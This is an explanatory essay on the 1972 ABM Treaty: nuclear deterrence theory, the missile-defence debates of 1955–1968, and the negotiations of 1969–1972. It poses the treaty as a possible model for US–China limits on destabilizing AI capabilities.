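# The 1972 ABM Treaty as a model for restraining destabilizing AI capabilities

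## What the treaty did, and the ideas behind nuclear deterrence

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. Each country could destroy the other, and the treaty left both populations almost unprotected. The reasoning was that both countries would be safer if neither could shield itself from the other's retaliation. Whether the United States and China could strike a similar bargain over artificial intelligence (AI) depends largely on whether the same reasoning holds for some AI capability.

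President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The same day they signed a companion accord, the Interim Agreement, which limited the overall level of offensive missile forces, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The treaty entered into force on 3 October. It allowed each country two small defended areas (a later amendment cut this to one), with at most 100 interceptor missiles in each. According to the official narrative published with the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each country "leaves unchallenged the penetration capability" of the other's retaliatory missiles. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 in his *Remarks Announcing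 the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, citing the need for defences against terrorists and "rogue states". The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

### Retaliation as protection

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns for the first few minutes of its flight and then coasts along an arc towards its target. It carries a warhead, which holds the nuclear explosive and is the part that reaches the target. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies from land on one continent to a target on another; other long-range missiles fly from submarines. An interceptor is a missile meant to destroy an incoming missile or warhead before it lands, and it needs radars to track the target and a launcher to fire from. The treaty therefore defined an ABM system as interceptors, launchers and radars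 together.

A country without a working shield can still protect itself by threatening to strike back, a strategy called nuclear deterrence. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) examined what makes such a threat work. He was concerned about a first strike, an opening nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. Even a huge arsenal deters nobody if the enemy can destroy it this way. Deterrence therefore requires second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a first strike and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. On this view, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one.

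Schelling explained the difference with a gunfight in the Old West. Either man could kill the other with his revolver, but it was not certain that both would die. Each man therefore had a reason to draw first, and another because he suspected his opponent was thinking the same way. If both had known that they would live long enough to return fire accurately, neither would have gained anything by drawing first.

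When two countries both have a second-strike capability, each can devastate the other in retaliation and neither can prevent it. This condition is called mutual vulnerability. Schelling compared it to the old practice of exchanging hostages, in which rulers who distrusted each other backed their promises by handing over people they cared about. Nuclear missiles make each country's civilians hostages while they remain at home. Many people find the resulting conclusion repellent, because it treats a weapon that can only kill civilians as defensive. Its owner gains nothing by firing it first, while a missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their shelters tempts its owner to fire early. Targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems, rather than its cities, is called counterforce.

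Schelling also worked through an example in which a country needs 100 surviving missiles to threaten adequate punishment, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the ground. An attacker who fires *k* missiles at each of *N* targets will leave, on average, *N*/2^*k* of them intact. Against 200 missiles, one shot at each leaves 100, so the attacker needs just over 200 to get below the threshold. Against 400 the attacker needs two shots at each, or 800, and against 800 it needs three at each, or 2,400. The advantage the attacker needs rises from about one-to-one to three-to-one. Large arsenals on both sides may therefore be more stable than small ones, because a country that cheated would have to hide many more missiles to gain a decisive lead. Schelling called this picture greatly simplified, and it assumes that the attacker fires everything at once without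 seeing which shots have hit. He did not offer it as a case for arms races, but it shows why people who thought this way about nuclear weapons judged each limit by its effect on the incentive to strike first, and did not assume that fewer weapons were safer.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Crisis stability is the absence of a strong incentive to strike first during a confrontation. James Acton's *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013) describes several cases in which it came under strain. In one, on 18 October 1969, at the height of a border conflict between China and the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put his country's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack. An alert can make weapons harder to destroy, for instance by dispersing mobile ones, but dispersal raises the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch, and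 the other side may see the alert as preparation to fire.

Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong incentive to build more weapons in response to the other's. Until 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been content with a limited force of long-range weapons. Early that year he learned that during the previous summer's Berlin crisis, American officials had examined a plan for a first strike. In Acton's account, worry about whether Soviet forces would survive such a strike appears to have contributed to Khrushchev's decision to authorise a major build-up.

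Acton regards both as the same problem on different timescales. A government that fears a first strike can fire within minutes, raise its alert level within hours, or spend years building more missiles. The two conditions together are usually called strategic stability. The ABM Treaty does not use the term, but the historian David Holloway, as reported in Russia in Global Affairs, found both elements in its preamble, where the parties declared that limits on missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms and would lower the risk of nuclear war.

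Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter doubted that weapons matter this much. They argued in 1988 that the theory wrongly assumes countries attack mainly because they mistakenly expect to be attacked. Wars have political causes, and few start with a calculation about missile silos. Acton agrees about the politics but denies that it undermines the theory, because Schelling claimed only that if relations have already broken down for some other reason, it is better that nobody feels pressed to fire first. This reply seems right, though it leaves a more modest theory than some of its Cold War users had in mind. Their mathematical models included the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles but left out panic, bad advice and misunderstanding, which were hard to quantify. A treaty on missile defences could close off one route to nuclear war without closing off the others.

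### Why a shield can look like part of an attack

Interceptors kill nobody on the ground, but a rival fears what they could do in combination with a first strike.

Schelling's numbers illustrate why interceptors help a country that attacks first much more than one that waits to be attacked. In this example, one country has 800 missiles. If its rival fires two at each of them, 200 survive on average, which is twice the number needed for adequate punishment, so the rival has no reason to attack. The rival then builds 150 interceptors, and we generously assume that all of them work. Against an unprovoked attack by all 800 missiles, the interceptors are almost worthless because 650 missiles get through. But if the rival strikes first, the interceptors stop three-quarters of the 200 surviving missiles, and only 50 arrive.

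Acton likewise describes the worry that an attacker could destroy most of a country's missiles before launch and use defences to "mop up" the rest. In a crisis, the country facing this threat may feel it must use its missiles or lose them. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), gives this as the reason that strategists class effective missile defences as "offensive" or "destabilizing". Over a longer period, the threatened country can build more missiles until enough would survive and get through. It could generally do this more cheaply than its opponent could add interceptors.

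This argument allows for some defences. Schelling thought that an air defence with an even chance of saving Chicago from a very large bomb was a discouraging prospect, but that one guaranteeing the survival of a large part of the American striking force would make retaliation more certain and a Soviet first strike less attractive. The treaty's negotiators left some room for such defences by allowing one of the two permitted areas to protect an ICBM field.

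President Reagan (1983), who wanted a national shield, proposed a long research programme on missile defence in *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*. In the same speech, he admitted that defences paired with offensive weapons could seem to be "fostering an aggressive policy". The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov did see them that way. In a *Pravda* interview quoted in Time's *Reagan for the Defense*, he called the plan "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union" and argued that nobody could separate offensive from defensive weapons.

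Reagan's case against mutual vulnerability was moral as much as military. "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" he asked. If deterrence fails even once, through an accident or a leader who does not weigh the consequences, retaliation cannot save the people already hit, but a shield might have saved some of them. Bush later called the idea that fear of mutual destruction would keep the peace a "grim theory". Maurer reports a more technical objection from some scholars, who doubt that weapons divide neatly into stabilising and destabilising kinds, or that a government can tell which kind its rival is deploying. Defenders of mutual vulnerability can concede that it is a bad condition to live in, but they need to show that trying to escape it would be more dangerous. That depends on how well the shield would work and how the other side would respond.

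### Capabilities that both rivals would rather do without

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) asked more generally which technical achievements, available to both the United States and its enemies, Americans should wish had never happened. One of his candidates was the missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles. He argued that enemies can "jointly deplore" such a development and may find ways to offset it together without trusting each other. He even suspected that open distrust would help, because pretending to trust each other makes it harder to see where the common interest lies.

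He also saw difficulties. Deciding whether a technology is stabilising takes a good deal of analysis, experts will disagree, and the answer may soon go out of date. For example, a satellite that seems useful for warning of an attack one year may look like a targeting aid the next. Neither side could simply stop looking for destabilising technologies, either. In *The Strategy of Conflict* Schelling wrote that the United States had to search hard for ways to detect missile submarines, since the Soviet Union might otherwise find one first, but that Americans should perhaps also hope that the problem had no solution. Submarines that nobody can find give both sides a dependable means of retaliation.

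The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, supplied a way to state such preferences exactly. He compared two games. In the Stag Hunt, which he took from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each prefers that outcome to chasing a rabbit alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates. Applied to a military capability, the two games give these rankings, from best (1) to worst (4):

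| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side has it | 1 | 2 |
| This side alone has it | 2 | 1 |
| Both sides have it | 3 | 3 |
| The rival alone has it | 4 | 4 |

Missile defences belong in the right-hand column if the argument about shields is right, at least for a government that would welcome being the only one protected. Each side would like its own shield and fears the other's, but would rather that neither had one than that both did. Jervis argued that if the game goes on indefinitely, each player is willing to give up the power to cheat provided that the other is under the same restraint. Governments sometimes overlook this option. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared the results if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and recommended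 building without considering the case in which neither did.

Two countries may both prefer that neither has a capability and still fail to reach an agreement. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest obstacle to cooperation. A country that could survive its rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does, but one that would be ruined has to act at the first ambiguous sign. Any such agreement therefore also depends on how much damage one side could do by cheating before the other responded.

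Extending the question to AI requires defining three terms. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of the day. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by what the systems can do, with no fixed threshold for size or training. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, counted in operations or in specialised chips. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, as cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks.

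Most uses of AI plainly fail Schelling's test. A bargain like the ABM Treaty is possible only if both governments would rather neither had a capability than both had it. Two governments that expect AI to produce better medicines would rather both have it, so they have nothing to trade. A government may also fear a capability in its rival's hands but still prefer a race to a mutual ban, perhaps because it expects to win. Is there an AI capability that the United States and China would each like to have alone, but would rather both lack than both have?

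## How missile defences came to be judged dangerous, 1955–1968

In the 1950s both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted missile defences, and the American officials who resisted building them mostly doubted that they would work. The argument that missile defences would be dangerous even if they worked became official American thinking only in the mid-1960s, and Soviet leaders at first found it perverse.

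### Decoys, saturation and blackout

In March 1955 the U.S. Army asked Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, for an 18-month study of how to defend the country against the threats of the 1960s. The engineers expected to focus on fast aircraft while keeping ballistic missiles in mind as a harder problem, according to *History of ABM Development*. This work led to Nike Zeus, a nuclear-armed interceptor. By 1959 the Army wanted 120 Nike Zeus batteries, typically with 50 missiles each, for $13 to $14 billion.

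Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, thought Zeus would have failed. He explained why in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in late 1966. The interceptor was slow, so it had to take off long before the incoming warhead re-entered the atmosphere. In space, with no air to slow it down, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The radars also turned mechanically and could follow only a few objects at a time. The Army planned to fire three interceptors at each incoming missile, so a battery of 50 would have run out after 16 or 17 missiles. An attacker could therefore saturate the defence by sending more objects than it could track or shoot at.

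President Eisenhower refused to start production of the Zeus missile defence system before the Army had tested it, and all but one of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported him. *Stopping Sentinel* (2019) credits scientific advisers inside the government with much of the resistance to Zeus and its successor, Nike-X.

Engineers designed Nike-X in 1961 and 1962 to solve these problems. Its new radars steered their beams electronically and could follow many more objects. Its short-range interceptor, Sprint, could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds, so the defenders could wait until the air had slowed the light decoys and then fire at the warheads, which slow down later. But each battery protected an area only about 25 miles in radius. An attacker could explode warheads on the ground outside that area and let the wind carry radioactive fallout over the city.

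In 1965 the Pentagon therefore began work on a second interceptor, Spartan, whose range of more than 400 nautical miles would let about a dozen batteries give some cover to the whole country. Spartan was designed to destroy warheads in space with X-rays from its own nuclear explosion, so it again had to tell warheads from decoys without air to separate them.

Long-range defence also made the defenders more vulnerable to radar blackout. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere creates a region that radar cannot penetrate. The region is larger at high altitude, and it appears larger to low-frequency radars, which the long-range defence needed for searching. An attacker could set off a warhead early to cause a blackout, and the defenders' own interceptors would have a similar effect. Raising the radar frequency helped but cost more. McNamara wrote that the United States did not know how many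 such explosions would blind its radars, because there had been too few high-altitude tests. When he wrote, one of the six Sprint tests had been a complete success and Spartan was still only a design.

Soviet engineers ran into similar trouble. One of their interceptors hit a ballistic missile in a March 1961 test, and that year Khrushchev boasted that Soviet antimissiles could hit a fly in the sky, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Caesars Sieges and ABM*. The A-35 system, which they began installing around Moscow in 1965, relied on a large, slow interceptor and mechanically steered radars of the type the Americans had given up. U.S. intelligence expected it to do well against a small attack but badly against a heavy one. In 1967 a Soviet defence ministry commission decided against completing it, partly because it could not cope with MIRVs (several warheads on one missile, each able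 to hit a different target). The Soviet Union finished four of the eight planned battle stations, which were to have 16 interceptors each.

### The price of one more warhead

An imperfect defence might still be worth having if it were cheap enough. Strategists used the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of the interceptors needed to stop one more warhead with the price of that warhead. If the warhead is cheaper, the attacker can stay ahead of the defence indefinitely, even if every interceptor works as designed.

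McNamara made a careful version of this calculation in his 1966 memorandum. He estimated how much the Soviet Union would have to spend on mobile missiles to offset each dollar the United States spent on missile defence. The answer depended on how many American deaths Soviet leaders thought they had to threaten. The Soviet Union would have to spend 25 cents if 22 million deaths were enough, one dollar if it needed to threaten 44 million, and about $1.67 if it needed to threaten 66 million.

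These figures favour the offence less than the usual summary of the argument, which holds that attacking is always cheaper than defending. In January 1968 McNamara judged that the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population would deter Moscow. The same share of the American population expected in the mid-1970s would be roughly 44 to 55 million people, and at that level the offence had no cost advantage. But he warned that American systems of this kind usually cost 50 to 100 per cent more than estimated, which would give the offence the advantage again if the Soviet missiles cost no more than estimated.

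McNamara based his argument more on Soviet determination than on cost. He thought it virtually certain that Moscow would spend whatever it took to keep its ability to retaliate. He compared a lighter shield, with extra protection for 25 cities, costing about $10 billion, with a heavier one for 50 cities, costing about $19 billion. The table gives his estimates of American deaths, in millions, in an all-out war in 1976.

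| American defence | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 |
| Lighter shield, no Soviet response | 15 | 15 |
| Lighter shield, Soviet Union adds 200 missiles | 90 | 75 |
| Heavier shield, no Soviet response | 10 | 5 |
| Heavier shield, Soviet Union adds 650 missiles | 75 | 70 |

McNamara concluded that a shield would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense". The estimates still showed the heavier shield saving 25 million Americans in a Soviet first strike, even after the Soviet Union had responded to the shield, and some readers might consider that meaningful. But the estimates left out deaths from firestorms and disease, and they assumed that the interceptors worked well. McNamara also noted that small changes in the forces or the pattern of attack could shift the figures a good deal.

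### Why the same shield is worth more to an attacker

McNamara expected Soviet planners to focus on the right-hand column, in which the United States strikes first and the Soviet Union retaliates with what is left. The previous section's example of 800 missiles showed why interceptors weaken retaliation so much. It assumed that every interceptor worked, but the result holds even if some miss.

Suppose that two rivals have 1,000 warheads each and that one also has 100 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of stopping one warhead. On average, the interceptors will stop 80 warheads. If the other side attacks with everything it has, 920 warheads get through, and the shield's owner is destroyed almost as thoroughly as it would have been without the shield. If the owner instead attacks first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads on the ground, the rival can fire back only 100, of which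 20 get through. The shield stops 8 per cent of a full attack but 80 per cent of the retaliation, so it is far more useful to its owner when the owner strikes first.

To get 100 warheads through in retaliation, the rival now needs 180 to survive. If it still expects to lose nine out of ten, it needs 1,800 in total, so it would have to add 800 warheads to offset 100 interceptors. It might be cheaper to protect the warheads it already has, for example by moving them to submarines. Either way, a small defence gives the rival a reason to start a large programme.

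The example overstates how well the defence would work, because it assumes that no interceptor is wasted on a decoy and no radar is disabled. Twenty warheads could also destroy twenty cities, and few leaders would call a first strike with that result a success. Military planners, however, tend to assume that enemy weapons will work well. For the calculations above, McNamara assumed that Soviet interceptors would be as good as Nike-X, although he believed that they were far worse.

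A shield's benefit to an attacker and to a victim also differs most when the shield is thin. In McNamara's table, the lighter shield saved a great many Americans whoever fired first, if the Soviet Union did not respond to its deployment. That shield had 2,300 interceptors against a projected Soviet force of at most about 1,600 missile warheads. A shield that thick would threaten the rival's ability to retaliate under any circumstances, giving the rival even more reason to respond.

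### Kosygin's objection

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, heard this argument in London in February 1967, when British ministers asked him to consider a mutual halt to missile defences. According to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy". He said any child knew that offensive weapons were cheaper, but asked what sort of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". If every country could perfect its defences, he argued, nuclear war would be neutralised and mankind could live in peace.

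In the same conversation Kosygin conceded much of the American case. He accepted that defences on one side encourage the other to build more offensive weapons, and said he did not want to develop ABM systems because they were very costly. But he objected to limiting defences alone, predicting that the money saved would go into offensive missiles.

President Lyndon Johnson and McNamara tried to persuade Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin in June 1967, when he met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. According to Benjamin Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons over lunch on 23 June. Kosygin asked what mankind could hope to gain if the two countries gave up defences and went on building everything else. He said he would agree if McNamara would consider the whole arms race together. McNamara answered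 that he had proposed exactly that, but in the afternoon Kosygin was still shocked by an earlier speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. A photograph caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

Two days later Johnson asked repeatedly when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin offered to bring a delegation of experts but saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later said privately that it had been a mistake to have McNamara make his case in front of so many people. Dobrynin had found him much more convincing in a private talk.

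Dobrynin also indicated that the Soviet government had argued over the question at length. By August 1968 it had agreed to formal talks. The Office of the Historian notes that Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia on the eve of the announcement, and the talks did not begin under Johnson. By early 1972 the press was reporting that Soviet negotiators had proposed banning all missile defences except, perhaps, those around the two capitals.

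Why Moscow changed its position is uncertain. *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972), written for the Pentagon, offered three possible explanations: Soviet leaders had given up their traditional faith in defence, had concluded that they could not build an effective system, or hoped to stop the American one while secretly preparing their own. The 1967 commission's verdict on the A-35 fits the second explanation. If that was the main reason, Soviet leaders could have wanted a treaty without accepting the American theory of why defences were dangerous.

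### Sentinel and its critics

On 18 September 1967, with no talks in sight, McNamara announced that the United States would build a light missile defence, soon named Sentinel, against the small force of ICBMs that China might have in the 1970s. His speech was largely a case against missile defence. In the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara (1967) said that American security rested on an "assured-destruction capability", his term for a second-strike capability. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records another passage, in which he warned of an "action-reaction phenomenon" where the Soviet Union would respond to a heavy American system by adding enough offensive weapons to cancel it out.

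Rathjens and Kaysen, two former officials who opposed missile defence, later attributed the decision to election-year politics, because Johnson feared that Republicans would attack him for leaving the country undefended. Time's *The ABM* judged in 1969 that domestic politics had counted for at least as much as foreign policy. McNamara himself had acknowledged that the grounds for it were "marginal". Still, his 1966 draft had already recommended a light system, together with negotiations to limit missile defences. He estimated that the system could cut American deaths in an attack by a Chinese force of 75 missiles from ten million to one million. But he wrote that China was unlikely to have many ICBMs before the mid-1970s and that nothing justified a crash programme.

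In March 1968, Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, physicists who had worked on nuclear weapons, argued in *Scientific American* that a country able to build an ICBM could also build cheap devices for getting past Sentinel. An attacker could surround each warhead with metal-coated balloons or with chaff, fine wire that reflects radar. In space these would travel along with the warhead, so the defenders would have to fire Spartan missiles at all of them or guess which to target. The attacker could also black out the radars by setting off a nuclear explosion first. The defenders had to settle their design years ahead and build it in the open, while the attacker could study it before choosing a tactic. A heavier system would face the same tricks from the better-equipped Soviet Union.

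Garwin and Bethe nevertheless expected Sentinel to feed the arms race, because it would create pressure for a heavy system and the Soviet Union would prepare for one. Even a shield that would not work could lead a rival to build more missiles to overcome it, and American planners were already reacting to Soviet defences in this way. In 1966 they knew of two new Soviet systems, one around Moscow and another near Tallinn. Intelligence analysts disagreed about whether the Tallinn system could stop missiles at all, and it later turned out to be for shooting down aircraft. McNamara planned on the assumption that the Soviet Union would defend its major cities by the early 1970s. As a hedge, the Pentagon sped up work on a new submarine missile and prepared to put three separately aimed warheads on its Minuteman ICBMs. It had also spent about $1.2 billion in five or six years on devices for getting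 past defences.

Many people who lived near the proposed sites simply objected to having interceptors close to their homes. Mack, a critic at the University of Washington, wrote to local newspapers and city officials to ask where the Army planned to put them. By early summer 1968 he could report that at least seven of the first ten announced locations were very close to population centres, according to *Stopping Sentinel*. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that by the end of the decade both experts and the public widely condemned missile defences.

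### Brennan's case for defence

Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute think tank, thought this consensus was backwards. "We should prefer live Americans to dead Russians," he wrote in 1969 (quoted in The Atlas Society's *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense*). Brennan (1969) proposed in *For the ABM* that both countries build massive defences for their populations instead of adding to their offensive forces. He could accept mutual vulnerability as a temporary arrangement, but not as a permanent system designed to kill millions of innocent civilians if it failed.

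He and his co-authors also denied that the Soviet Union was bound to respond with more missiles. Boylan and colleagues pointed out that it had not significantly improved its bombers when the United States strengthened its air defences in the 1950s. Soviet commentators did not attack Sentinel, which was meant to protect cities. They became hostile only after President Nixon redirected the programme in 1969 to guard missile silos, and even then they complained mostly about the arms industry. American theorists had considered defending silos harmless. The Soviet Union might well answer American interceptors with interceptors of its own. That would also be an arms race, but it would leave each country able to kill far fewer people. In 1968 McNamara himself had estimated that defences costing $10 to $20 billion could cut American deaths in certain wars from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million.

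Some of Brennan's opponents mainly doubted the technology. Brennan told Time that an attacker now had to spend as much as the defender to keep pace. Simon Ramo, vice chairman of the electronics company TRW, replied that with a tenth of the ABM budget "I could wreck the system." The physicist Alvin Saperstein said he would live with interceptors in his back yard if he thought they were effective.

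Others argued that even a fairly good defence would change little. McGeorge Bundy, the former national security adviser, wrote that any real leader would regard ten bombs on ten cities as "a disaster beyond history". On this view, a defence that let through a few dozen warheads would make war no more thinkable and a country not much safer. Brennan and his co-authors answered that deterrence depends on what a particular ruler finds unacceptable, and that someone in the Kremlin might accept heavy losses for a large enough prize. If so, the difference between 10 million and 120 million dead matters a great deal.

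The Soviet record partly supports Brennan. Moscow was already speeding up its ICBM deployment in 1966, before the United States had decided to build any missile defence, so American interceptors cannot have been the only cause of the build-up. The clearest case of a government increasing its offensive power in response to defences was American, a reaction to the Soviet systems around Moscow and Tallinn. It shows that such reactions happen, but it is weak evidence of how Soviet leaders would have responded to American defences.

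A more serious problem with Brennan's proposal was the period before both shields were complete. He hoped that an emphasis on defence would make it easy to agree on a limit for offensive weapons. But while thousands of warheads remained, the country ahead in building interceptors would have the attacker's advantage in the example above, and the other would have reason to add missiles until it caught up. Carl Kaysen argued in 1968 that wider defences would also make both governments less sure that their retaliation would get through, and so less willing to sign any agreement.

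## Why Washington and Moscow both signed, 1969–1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and produced the ABM Treaty two and a half years later. Declassified American documents give reason to doubt that theorists such as Schelling had persuaded Washington to accept mutual vulnerability as a doctrine, and Cameron (2025) writes only that American policymakers "allegedly" followed the theorists. The textbook account is that they had persuaded Washington by 1972, and that Washington had persuaded Moscow to accept the doctrine too.

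On 23 May 1969, national security adviser Henry Kissinger sent Nixon an analysis of possible agreements, which Burr (2001) includes in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. Kissinger wrote that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would help the Soviet Union retaliate after an American first strike. He doubted that a president would be as resolute in a crisis if the Soviets could retaliate more heavily. He therefore saw reliable Soviet retaliation as a drawback of the ban, whereas a believer in mutual vulnerability would have seen it as a benefit. Yet on 15 June 1972, after the administration had lost a long fight over funding, he told members of Congress that the treaty "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems", which was close to McNamara's old argument.

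### Safeguard and the tied vote

Nixon had promised conservative voters in 1968 that he would restore American strategic superiority. In March 1969 his Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, which would place Sentinel's interceptors and radars at a dozen sites across the country. Some sites would guard fields of Minuteman ICBMs, and the network would provide a light defence against Chinese missiles or an accidental launch. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought that American precision manufacturing, electronics and computers would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviet Union could build, according to Maurer in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation at SALT, wanted to ban missile defences as soon as possible.

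In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first two missile defence sites, in North Dakota and Montana, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Senators worried about the arms race, the influence of the arms industry and whether the system would work. Most of the scientists they heard from opposed the system. According to *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), Herman Kahn, one of Brennan's co-authors, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who normally spoke in public on defence opposed missile defences.

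By the autumn Laird and Packard had concluded that Congress would not pay for twelve sites in the near future. They began to favour a strict treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress would allow the United States. The State Department and Smith's agency already wanted strict limits because they thought the weapons were dangerous.

Jervis's table of preferences, set out earlier, helps to explain the Pentagon's change of mind. Laird would still have liked both countries to build missile defences, since he expected the American ones to be better, but the Senate had made this unlikely. He now feared that without a treaty only the Soviet Union would have a large system, and he preferred tight limits on both sides to that.

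### From one site each to four against one

In April 1970 the American delegation proposed that each country defend only its capital. The Soviet Union was already building a system around Moscow, while the United States had none around Washington and Congress had little interest in paying for one. The proposal would also have required the Americans to give up the two sites that the Senate had barely approved, so it went further than the limit Laird wanted. Burr calls its origin "murky". According to the National Security Archive, Kissinger apparently expected the Soviets to refuse. A refusal would have helped the White House ask Congress for more Safeguard sites. The Soviet delegates were interested at once, and Laird worried that news of their interest would leak and damage Safeguard in Congress. Kissinger later described accepting the capital-only plan as a mistake he could not explain.

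A Senate debate in the summer of 1970 then suggested that Congress might pay for more sites if they guarded only missile fields. Laird and Packard regretted the April offer and began pressing for better terms. In March 1971 Nixon told Rogers that the delegation should propose four missile-field sites for the United States and only Moscow for the Soviet Union. He wanted to bring the negotiating position "in line with our budget requests", and he knew his negotiators considered the proposal hopeless. When they presented it, the Soviet delegates asked why the Americans would not keep to the plan the two sides already largely agreed on.

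The military argument for the extra sites was weak. In January 1971 two members of Kissinger's staff estimated that a four-site Safeguard would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defence, against the worst Soviet threat they foresaw for 1979. In August Kissinger told Harold Brown, a member of the delegation, that he had "no military rationale" for the missile sites. He thought he had to keep asking for them because the administration had requested them from Congress and because they put pressure on Moscow. The table lists the offers as Burr records them.

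| Date | American proposal | Soviet response |
|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | One site each, around the capital | Interested at once |
| August 1970 | No sites at all, as an alternative | Reaffirmed the capital-only plan |
| March 1971 | Four missile fields for the United States, Moscow for the Soviet Union | Refused |
| July 1971 | Each side chooses its capital or three missile fields | Refused |
| August 1971 | Each side chooses its capital or two missile fields | By September, proposed a capital and one missile field each |
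| April 1972 | Two sites each, with some choice of type | Agreed to a capital and one missile field each |

The Pentagon, meanwhile, wanted to put several short-range interceptors beside every ICBM silo, thousands in all, while the Soviet Union kept only its Moscow site. Maurer writes that Nixon and Kissinger rejected this because they had concluded that Moscow would accept only equality. But in papers he prepared for a secret trip to Moscow in April 1972, Kissinger still planned to refuse equal terms and seek slightly better ones.

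Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, had already unintentionally bypassed Kissinger. On a flight back from a skiing trip in Lapland, he and two Soviet counterparts worked out a plan that allowed each country two ABM sites, with about 100 interceptors at each. On 22 April, Brezhnev read much the same plan aloud to Kissinger and described it as a reflection of the American proposal. Kissinger accepted it and joked, with some irritation, that Garthoff was an adviser to the Soviet delegation.

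### Three purposes, two timetables

Maurer uses the treaty as an example of people with different theories of war supporting the same agreement. He distinguishes three purposes of arms control. People who blame war on the arms industry and its allies in government want disarmament, and value each treaty as a step towards dismantling both the weapons and those institutions. Others blame weapons that reward whoever strikes first. They want stability, so they try to limit those weapons and protect forces that can survive an attack. A third group blames aggressive states and wants advantage, through treaties that hold those states back while keeping more peaceful ones ahead. Anyone who believes that superior strength deters aggressors has reason to think an unequal treaty makes war less likely, even though seeking advantage can look cynical.

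One person could hold more than one of these views. In his 1969 analysis, Kissinger hoped for an agreement that would preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". In 1972 the treaty's supporters were mainly people seeking stability or advantage. Supporters of disarmament took up the treaty in the 1980s, arguing that limits on defences would make deep cuts in offensive weapons possible.

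The two groups could support the same text because they expected to benefit at different times. Smith and Rogers thought missile defences were inherently destabilising, so they wanted immediate and permanent restrictions. Laird and Packard expected the technology to improve and hoped Congress would eventually be more willing to fund it. Until then, they thought, the treaty would hold back Soviet defences while American research continued.

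The Pentagon and its allies on Kissinger's staff fought for provisions that make sense only if they wanted to keep the option of building more defences later. They kept the right to operate a site, continue testing and research new kinds of defence, and they insisted on a right to withdraw, which the Soviet delegates thought unnecessary. A complete ban would have been easier to check, because any test would have been a violation. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of undetected Soviet cheating to keep their own options. The US Department of Defense's Safeguard request for the 1973 budget still listed "the option for full Safeguard deployment of 12 sites".

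They needed those options because the treaty gave them little in the short run. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office listed the criticisms the administration expected. One was that the United States would be left with a "worthless ICBM defense and useless Washington defense that no one wants". The Soviet Union, by contrast, would get some protection for Moscow against Chinese, British and French missiles.

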